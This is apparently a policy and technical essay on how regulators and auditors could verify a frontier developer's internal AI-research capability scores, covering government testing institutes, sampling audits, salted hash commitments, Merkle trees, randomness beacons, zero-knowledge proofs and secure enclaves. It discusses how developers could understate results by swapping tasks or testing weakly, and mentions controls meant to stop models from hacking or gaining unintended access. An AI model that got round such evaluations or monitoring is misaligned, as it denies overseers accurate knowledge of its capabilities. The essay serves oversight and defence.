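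A voluntary scheme also lets the least cooperative developers stay out. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, and the European Commission can request documents it needs to check compliance. Regulators could base such a request on the list of data that METR received from Anthropic, beginning with internal benchmark results, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

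## Testing and review by government institutes

Anthropic invited METR in and decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. A government institute can be in a stronger position. It can hold classified information, which some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge require, and it can keep results secret from a developer's rivals. In the EU, it can also demand documents that a developer would rather not share.

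Security clearance matters less for testing AI research ability than for testing weapons-related abilities, because the tasks in a developer's internal suite are usually trade secrets rather than state secrets. Still, a developer that hesitates to show 120 confidential tasks to a small nonprofit has less reason to refuse a government institute with secure rooms and vetted staff.

There is no public record of the UK, US or EU institute ever having checked a developer's internal suite of AI research tasks.

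| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developers' consent | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| What it receives | Models before and after release | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Model Reports, plus documents and model access on demand |
| Published tests close to AI research | Software engineering and self-replication | Machine-learning engineering, in 2024 | None |
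| Published check of an internal task suite | None | None | None |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has no statutory right to test models, so it relies on developers for access, though it claims "priority access to top models". It tests leading systems before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

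The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been interested in the automation of AI research since at least 2024, when it paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about how to evaluate this automation. Its published tests mostly measure related skills. RepliBench, which AISI released in April 2025, tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that these abilities were increasing fast.

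The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person about an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. This is good evidence that models rapidly improved at a skill AI research needs, but much weaker evidence about a private test suite whose tasks take days. The best models have also improved a great deal since the report was published.

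AISI also tracks models' time horizon on cyberattack tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that trend too. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. An institute that tests regularly can correct its estimate within months, but a regulator still relying on the November figure in spring would have badly underestimated the growth.

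### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. It signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On 5 May 2026 the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, which can take place in classified environments. The announcement concerns national security and mentions neither AI research ability nor developers' own task suites.

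The centre has tested AI research ability at least once. In November 2024, under an earlier name, it published a joint pre-release evaluation with AISI of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US team used public problems in which the model had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. On a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most that people had achieved), the model averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best other model tested. These percentages measure the size of the improvement, so they are not comparable with a share of tasks solved, such as the 41%.

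The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, added a second route. It directed officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber skills, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

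The order does little to help check AI research ability. Models qualify based on their skill at cyberattacks, and the 30-day period is a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. The period ends when the model is released, so the order sets no date for testing a model that a company plans to keep for its own researchers. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

### The EU AI Office

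The AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel a developer to hand over documents or a model. Its staff may already have read some tasks from a developer's internal test suite in a Model Report without the public knowing. But the office has not published any model evaluations of its own, and none of its known requests to developers were for AI research scores.

### Running new tests or auditing the developer's

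An institute with limited time has to choose between running its own tasks on the model and checking the developer's test. The institute's own tasks have a big advantage because the developer didn't choose them and can't easily have tuned the model towards them. The institute can also give the same tasks to every company's models, but the results can't confirm the developer's result on its own test.

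Suppose a model solves 33 of an institute's 60 AI research tasks, or 55%, after the developer reported 41% on its own suite. The institute's tasks may be easier. Scores for several older models on both suites would help settle this. If the older models also did about 14 points better on the institute's tasks, the gap would be unremarkable. If they scored the same on both, the institute would have reason to suspect that the developer had tested the new model weakly. It would still need to investigate further, because a score from 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

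An audit of the developer's test can answer more specific questions, such as whether someone dropped runs or broke the grader. It can also be quite cheap if the institute picks the right tasks. Suppose the model failed 71 of the 120 tasks but would have solved 17 of those with better tools. If the institute reran ten randomly chosen failures with better tools, the chance of its finding at least one of the 17 would be

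$$1-\binom{54}{10}\Big/\binom{71}{10}\approx 0.95$$

One success could be luck, because models sometimes solve a task on the second try. So the institute should also rerun the same ten tasks with the developer's original tools and compare the results.

In either kind of check, someone also has to read what the agent did, because it can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, points out this risk in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

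An audit can't show how the model compares with a rival's, or whether the developer's test suite measures the right thing, even if the tests are well run. For a claim about a capability threshold, the institute should start with the audit, because the developer's own result determines the safeguards. Running a few of the institute's own tasks afterwards would help show whether the developer's suite is unusually hard.

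### Access and money

The UK and US institutes need developers to keep cooperating. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result, or asks for too many internal documents, may get less time with the next model. AISI already had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they want governments to trust them and to find flaws they missed. The 40 US evaluations suggest that voluntary access works reasonably well for security testing, but they don't show whether a developer would hand over its internal research tasks, which are closer to the core of its business.

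The US centre is also small. The Associated Press puts its budget at \$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised seven times that amount in commitments in six months. If each of the 120 tasks needed the \$3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for a research question, one run of the suite would cost \$360,000, or 3.6% of the centre's annual budget. The developer could supply the model for free, but the centre would still have to pay people able to judge the results. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

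### Political control and secrecy

In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, but a better-funded institute would be of little use to outsiders if they couldn't tell whether its findings had been softened.

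The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. In October the centre helped write guidance on handling incidents with AI agents, which recommends independent external auditors, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This guidance is too general to help anyone check a particular model's score.

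The rules for testing are secret too. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it didn't disclose the text, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

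ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework's text while it works on its own AI rules. Keeping a cyber benchmark classified makes sense because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train for the test. Those reasons hardly apply to the start date or to a list of the abilities the government tests.

Keeping a result secret can also mislead the public. If the centre found that the model could solve 55% of the developer's tasks, and told only the developer and the White House, everyone else would still see 41%. The developer could also truthfully say that the government had tested the model before release. To judge such a statement in a system card, a reader would need to know which abilities the institute tested, for how long, and whether it had seen the internal suite.

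### The White House accord and its external auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access
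- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

The auditor assesses controls, not capabilities, so it could meet all the accord's requirements without opening the internal task suite. It might come across the 52% run while inspecting how the company monitors its models, but it would have no duty to look for it or publish it. The companies also hire their own auditors, so the accord doesn't remove the conflict of interest that affects private evaluators.

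Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent third-party evaluation.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set when officials met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed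 standards to audit against. That leaves time to add a check of AI research scores to their assignment, but only if the companies want one.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, doesn't need the companies' agreement. It has opened an investigation into several leading AI developers, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and documents from companies. The commission isn't a testing institute and would struggle to judge the quality of a research task. But if a developer had used the 41% figure to mislead customers, the commission could demand the records of the other runs.

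## Fixing a secret task set in advance with a cryptographic commitment

An auditor who opens a developer's task files after a test can't tell from the files alone whether the developer has since dropped tasks, swapped them or changed the grader. The developer can make such changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the test. This is a short string computed from the secret files. The tasks stay secret, but if the developer later changes any of the files, they will no longer match the string.

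### What a hash function does

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. In a test from NoCherry's *Hashing Specification*, part of a draft system for preventing cherry-picking of data, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with a line break after the word it begins 5891b5b5.

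The only known practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash is to guess files and hash each guess. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, which a developer would need to commit to one task and later show another. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) notes that researchers produced such a pair for an older function, SHA-1, in 2017. A developer should therefore choose a function that is still secure.

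### Why the file needs a salt

A hash alone doesn't hide content that someone could guess. If a developer hashed a file containing only "49 of 120 tasks solved", a rival could hash all 121 possible results in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

The developer can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, before hashing. For a file $m$ and a salt $s$, the commitment is

$$C = H(s \,\|\, m)$$

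where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two strings. A rival would now have to guess the salt as well, and a 256-bit salt has about $10^{77}$ possible values. The developer keeps the salt secret and hands it over with the file when it opens the commitment. In the terms of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the commitment is then both hiding (it leaks nothing about the file) and binding (the developer can't open it to a different file).

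The full text of a research task is hard to guess, but some people know enough to make a very good guess. A former employee with an old copy of a task could hash it to find out whether it was still in the suite. Someone who had seen one task could try small variations on it.

The salt also has to be secret. *Hashmarks*, a 2023 proposal for tests of dangerous knowledge, hashes each correct answer with its question as the salt. Anyone who can read the question can test guesses against the hash, so the method protects only answers that are hard to guess. NoCherry's draft hashes the raw files with no salt, so a developer using it should add a random string to each task file before hashing it.

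### A Merkle tree over 200 tasks

With one hash for the whole suite, the developer would have to show a reviewer every task to prove that any of them was genuine. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a suite of 200 tasks, the developer first computes a salted hash for each task $t_i$, including its position $i$ in the list:

$$\text{leaf}_i = H(i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, t_i)$$

It then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 100 hashes. It repeats this to get 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally a single hash, the root. (When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unchanged.) Changing, dropping or moving any task changes the root.

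To open task 57, the developer gives the reviewer the task, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up, at most eight in all. The reviewer recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root. This confirms that task 57 was in the suite without revealing anything about the other 199. Each task needs its own salt because the reviewer receives the hash of a neighbouring task and could otherwise test guesses about it.

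The developer should also commit to the scoring code and the analysis plan. It can hash each with its own salt, then hash the results together with the task root, so that one published string covers everything. The hashing takes negligible time. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which commits to records of model training, measured 0.079 milliseconds for a salted hash of a small record.

### From commitment to comparison

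A full check has six steps:

1. The developer saves each task in its own file, together with everything the model will see. It freezes the scoring code and writes a plan that gives the model version, tools, token budget, number of attempts, rules for broken tasks and cheating, and the score that would cross the capability threshold.
2. It publishes the root and the number of tasks through an outside service that records the time. It also names the future source of randomness that will choose the sample.
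3. It runs the test and keeps a full record of every attempt.
4. It publishes the score, with a second root that covers the result and record for each task.
5. Public randomness picks 30 of the 200 tasks.
6. A reviewer, under confidentiality, receives those 30 tasks with their run records, checks them against both roots and regrades the answers with the committed code.

The randomness can come from a beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. One beacon, drand, combines the output of many servers, and anyone can verify its numbers, according to Cloudflare. It publishes a number every three seconds. The US standards institute NIST runs another beacon, which publishes once a minute. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification* accepts the NIST beacon as an alternative.

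Random selection isn't enough without the commitment, because a developer could edit a file after learning that the beacon had chosen it. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* contrasts this with drug testing in sport, where a sample from athlete 47 obviously belongs to that athlete.

The order of the steps matters just as much. Under NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, the beacon chooses the sample seconds after the commitment, before anyone has run a test. That suits a benchmark author who wants to publish a fair sample of tasks. But a developer that knew in advance which 30 tasks a reviewer would open could change the other 170 without risk of detection.

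The reviewer also has to check the run records, because a developer that had swapped a task could keep the original file and show that one, and it would still match the root. Only the record of what the model received could reveal the swap. Records can be forged too, so the reviewer should rerun a few of the tasks. Cryptographic proofs about the score could provide stronger assurance.

Hashing the task file has a weakness specific to AI research. A task may require the model to use the developer's training library, which changes every week. If the file refers only to "the current version", the hash doesn't fix the library's contents, so the developer must save a copy of the library with the task.

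### The chance of catching a change

If the developer altered $k$ of $N$ tasks and the reviewer opens $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one altered task is

$$P = 1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With 20 altered tasks out of 200 and 30 opened, this is about 97%. With only two altered tasks, it falls to 28%.

| Altered tasks | Most the score could move | Chance with 30 opened | Chance with 60 opened |
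|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 28% | 51% |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 5 points | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 10 points | 97% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two altered tasks, the reviewer would need to open 155 of the 200. That is rarely worth the trouble, because altering two tasks can change the score by at most one percentage point. To report 41% when a model's true score was 50%, the developer would have to alter at least 18 tasks, and a reviewer who opened 30 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the score is within a point or two of the threshold, the reviewer should ask to open all 200 tasks.

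Repeated checks also raise the chance of detection. A developer that altered two tasks in each of five tests would have an 80% chance of being caught at least once if each test were checked with a fresh draw of 30 tasks.

These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise an altered task when they see it, and that the developer hands over every task the beacon selects. The reviewer should count a missing file as altered, because otherwise the developer could hide an altered task by withholding its file.

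### What a commitment leaves open

**The tasks may be bad.** *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) published hashes of secret files and warned readers that the files "could be empty". A developer could likewise commit to 200 tasks that are impossibly hard or unlike real research. An expert can check for this by reading the opened tasks, which are a fair sample because the beacon chose them. If all 30 are sound, the expert can be 95% confident that fewer than 18 of the 200 are bad.

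**The model may have been weak or badly tested.** The developer can also commit to the model by hashing the file of numbers that defines it, which lets a reviewer check whether a later copy is the same. If the committed plan includes a token budget, the developer can't lower that budget later without a reviewer being able to tell. But the committed plan may describe a bad test, so an outside team still has to try to get a higher score.

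**The developer may have committed to other suites.** It could commit to five, run them all and open only the one with the most convenient score. If the model's true success rate is 50% and each suite has 200 tasks, the lowest of the five scores would average about 46% by chance alone. Sealed forecasts have the same problem, since someone who seals every possible prediction can always open a correct one later.

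The remedy is a public register of commitments. Each entry would list the developer, the suite's purpose, the number of tasks, the root and the beacon output that will choose the sample. Nobody could delete an entry, and the developer would have to complete each one with a result or an explanation. Clinical trial registers serve a similar purpose in medicine.

NoCherry's receipts are a step in this direction because they include the number of commitments made with the same signing key in the past hour and month. A developer could get around this by creating a new key, so whoever runs a register would have to check who holds each key.

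The register would also have to limit each suite to one draw, because NoCherry lets a user commit the same data again and get a fresh selection. If 20 of the 200 tasks were embarrassingly bad, a draw of 30 would miss all of them about 3% of the time. The developer would need about 31 draws on average to get a selection without them, which would take a minute and a half with drand.

Even a perfect register can't show suites that the developer never entered. The developer could run a suite privately and register it only if it liked the result. To prevent this, the developer could register a pool of 1,000 tasks and commit to the finished model before the beacon's output determines which 200 tasks count. The developer could still run all 1,000 privately, but it couldn't choose which ones determined the score.

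### Repairing tasks after the commitment

Large task suites nearly always contain mistakes, and some are found only when a model runs into them. Nusrat (2026) faced this problem in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations for which he published a SHA-256 commitment to a secret set of 1,200 test items. Before freezing the benchmark, he had compared its answers with those of a second program and rewritten five prompts that the comparison showed to be ambiguous. After testing 12 models, he read one of the official reports behind the questions and found two points that his items had misstated or left open.

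This affected the best models most. The top four had only nine answers marked wrong between them, and four of those followed the official report. Nusrat kept the frozen grading and reported how much the two problems changed.

A developer can do the same and also publish a repaired version. It should leave the original root in the register and add a second one, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them. The reviewer then receives the 200 leaf hashes for both versions. Unchanged tasks keep the same hash if the developer reuses their salts, so the reviewer can count the differences without reading any tasks. The reviewer should then open every changed task in both versions, rather than a random sample, because the changed tasks are few and are where a developer could cheat.

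As with excluded tasks, the developer should report the score both before and after repairs. If a model solved 82 of the 200 original tasks, and repairing six broken ones let it solve four more, its score would be 41% before and 43% after.

### Where people already use commitments

In science forecasting, *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) used SHA-256 hashes on 1 September 2026 to fix lists of predicted research topics and the program that produced them. It gives hashes for four lists, made with successive versions of the method, so readers can see that there was more than one attempt.

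Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues propose PeerBench for AI evaluation in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). Its test writers would commit to hashes of the questions and answers, and a random subset would later become public for others to check. NoCherry's code is in PeerBench's GitHub account.

A hash published with the results proves much less than one published before testing. The vendor report *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) came with hashes of 41 result files. These would reveal any later change to the files, but they can't show that the vendor chose the tasks before it saw the scores.

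Among developers, Anthropic uses commitments most extensively, for software vulnerabilities that its models have found. Publishing the details would help attackers, so the company lists a hash for each finding and reveals the details after the private disclosure period ends. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). A withdrawn entry keeps its hash and is marked "withdrawn", and a register of task suites should do the same. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider would have to record the time for a test suite, because the order of events is crucial.

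No developer appears to have published such a commitment for an internal suite of AI research tasks. Anthropic's ledger suggests that neither cost nor technical difficulty explains this. Developers may instead want to remain free to fix tasks without announcing it, or may not want a register to show how many suites they tried.

A developer could start by promising to reveal its old task suites. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes placing a copy of a deployed AI system in escrow and fixing in advance the conditions for its release, such as that public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. A developer could similarly agree to release a task suite once every new model scored near 100% on it. By then the tasks would be much less useful to a rival, and anyone could check all 200 against the root.

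## Proving a score without revealing the tasks or the model

Commitments can fix the 120 tasks, the scoring code and the model before a test, but the developer still runs the test and announces the 41% score itself. Two technologies could let outsiders confirm the score without seeing the tasks or the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in secret and signs a statement of which program ran.

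### How a proof can check a model's work

A language model's calculations consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An outsider can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that $A$ times $B$ gives $C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Redoing the work takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The outsider can instead pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

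$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about $3n^2$. With $n=4{,}096$, that is about 1,400 times less work. If each random number can take about 2 billion values, a wrong $C$ passes at most once in 2 billion tries.

Zero-knowledge systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to numbers that the developer has committed to but not revealed. For a private suite, the developer would commit to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the tasks and the scoring program. It would then prove that the program gave this model's answers to these tasks a score of 49 out of 120. The verifier would learn the score and little else, though current systems usually reveal the model's general design.

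### The original protocol

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration on many kinds of model. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. Software turns the circuit into a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
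2. The developer runs the model on the test questions as usual and records the inputs and outputs.
3. For each question, it proves that a model with a particular hash turned this input into this output.
4. It publishes the bundle of proofs. To hide the individual answers, it can instead publish one further proof that all the others are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score.
5. Later, anyone who receives an answer from the model in use can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

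Without the last step, a developer could prove a score of 41% for a weak model and give its staff a stronger one. Outsiders can't challenge a model that only staff use, because they never receive its answers. An evaluator embedded in the company could pick an answer from its internal platform and ask for proof that the scored model produced it.

The test questions in this design are public. A developer could instead publish only a hash of them, but South and colleagues warn that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum". The results become informative if a reviewer has read a sample of the tasks, or if the developer proves the scores of two models on the same hidden tasks.

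The method was very slow in 2024. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make and under three seconds to check. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates. The developer can run the model first and make the proofs afterwards, so making them doesn't have to delay the test.

### Proofs for large language models

Newer systems can handle models more than a million times that size. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* for models the size of GPT-2, and it needed about 22 seconds for a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

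*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves every token of a reply, and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents an independent researcher's design that builds on the same idea and checks random samples of the calculation.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
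| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one response | 8 MiB | By design; the full security proof is unfinished |

FlashProve looks the fastest, but its speed is for windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the one token after the window. Proving also still takes far longer than running a model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a production system needs to read the same text.

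Most of these systems also prove results from a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware and the way it groups requests, so an exact proof requires a version that works in whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 ranked a different next token first than the original did at about one position in seven. Converting two newer Qwen models lowered their scores by less than 2 points on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, but nobody has published the loss on research tasks that take hours, where small errors can build up. A developer would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the proven score might understate what the ordinary model can do.

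Song avoids the modified model by accepting small rounding differences and checking only random samples. This suits a customer checking whether a provider secretly switched to a cheaper model, but it is much less suitable for a capability test. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in a response without breaking the guarantee, and changing a few tokens can make a correct program fail. If a developer altered 1% of the tokens, 105 random samples would miss all the changes about 35% of the time.

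### How an enclave signs a result

An enclave runs the ordinary model at close to its ordinary speed, but outsiders have to trust the hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what is running inside one, a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. It publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
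2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware to the testing program.
3. The chip signs these hashes together with a new encryption key and a random number that the outsider has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected. If they match, the outsider encrypts their data so that only this enclave can read it.

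The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the owner of the computer can't read the data while the program runs.

Attestation alone covers only the software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the result. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log. A user can later use an enclave to confirm that the model answering their questions is the one that received the score.

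This arrangement can keep the model and the questions secret. The developer uploads its weights, the evaluator uploads its questions, and each gets only the results they agreed on in advance. But the developer's software for running the model may be secret too, and it could copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as matrix addition, that cannot send data anywhere.

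When the task suite is internal, the developer owns both the model and the tasks, so it would use the enclave mainly to convince outsiders that the score is real. An evaluator could also use an enclave to run its own secret research tasks on the developer's strongest model without giving the developer a chance to train on them.

### The pilots so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the idea with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes this small test, which ran GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the dataset were already public, so neither side had a secret to protect.

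Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. They asked a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, an agent would need 63 days to write 10 million tokens in the enclave and 14 hours on the GPU.

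The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the run on ordinary processors without an enclave. In the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the enclave and \$0.12 on the GPU, a factor of 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Google announced a much more realistic pilot in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The model ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used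 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, citing Nvidia's figures rather than a measurement from the pilot. Song cites overheads measured on an H100 of 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handled one. All of these are far smaller than the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

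The pilot was less independent than the name "double-blind" suggests, because the evaluators had to trust Google, the company they were testing, in several places where a mature system would let them check. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and check that they got the same hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

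### What it would cost to prove a research suite

Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens on each of the 120 tasks, in 50 stretches of 200,000, restarting from a summary each time its working memory fills up. Sable's longest published proof covers only 16,384 tokens, so an estimate has to allow for the extra length.

Solberg reports 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. The total number of tokens is the same. The longer sequence costs more because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the length. Fitting a curve to the two figures gives a proving time for $L$ tokens of about

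$$T(L) = 0.0125\,L + 7.2\times10^{-7}L^2 \text{ seconds}$$

For 200,000 tokens, this takes $2{,}500 + 28{,}800 = 31{,}300$ seconds, or 8.7 hours on one GPU. The 50 stretches would take 435 hours, and all 120 tasks would take about 52,000 hours. Sable's cost of 6.4 cents for 92.5 seconds is about \$2.50 an hour, so proving the whole suite would cost about \$130,000.

That price is for a model with 32 billion parameters. If a frontier model needed ten times as much calculation per token, the proofs would cost \$1.3 million and occupy 1,000 GPUs for about three weeks. A large developer could afford this for a score that determines its safeguards. Proofs for longer projects would cost much more. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's agents generated 6 billion tokens while formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same number as in five runs of this suite.

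Sable also wouldn't keep the model secret. Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. One run of the suite would need 6,000 proofs, so a fourth run would pass that number. A developer would need a system that hides the weights, and nobody has published how much computation such a system would take at these lengths.

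### Tools, networks and many processors

Even a proof that was practical to compute would cover only the model's own computation. In Anthropic's training-code test, a proof could show that Claude wrote certain tokens after reading an error message, but not that the message was true. A developer that wanted a low score could feed the model false error messages, and the proofs would still be valid. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee.

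A developer could also try to prove that the agent's tools ran correctly. That would be hardest for tasks in which the agent trains other models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, needed about 131 seconds for a 512-token check on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a training run can involve billions of tokens. A mathematical proof also can't show how long a program took on a real machine, which is what Anthropic's test measures.

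Zero-knowledge proofs would suit Anthropic's test of research judgement much better, because Claude only suggests a next step and a second copy of Claude judges it. If each session record fitted into 16,384 tokens, proving both copies' work on all 129 cases with Sable would take under 30 hours on one GPU and cost about \$70. Proving a frontier model's work would cost more, and the developer would need to hide the model's weights, but the test's structure suits a first trial.

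An enclave can run both the model and its tools, so it comes closer to covering a whole research task. If the suite costs \$360,000 to run, an overhead of 2.9% to 15.4% adds only about \$10,000 to \$55,000. The difficulty is the size of the system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. The Google pilot used one H100. Trask and colleagues list clusters of many connected machines as future work.

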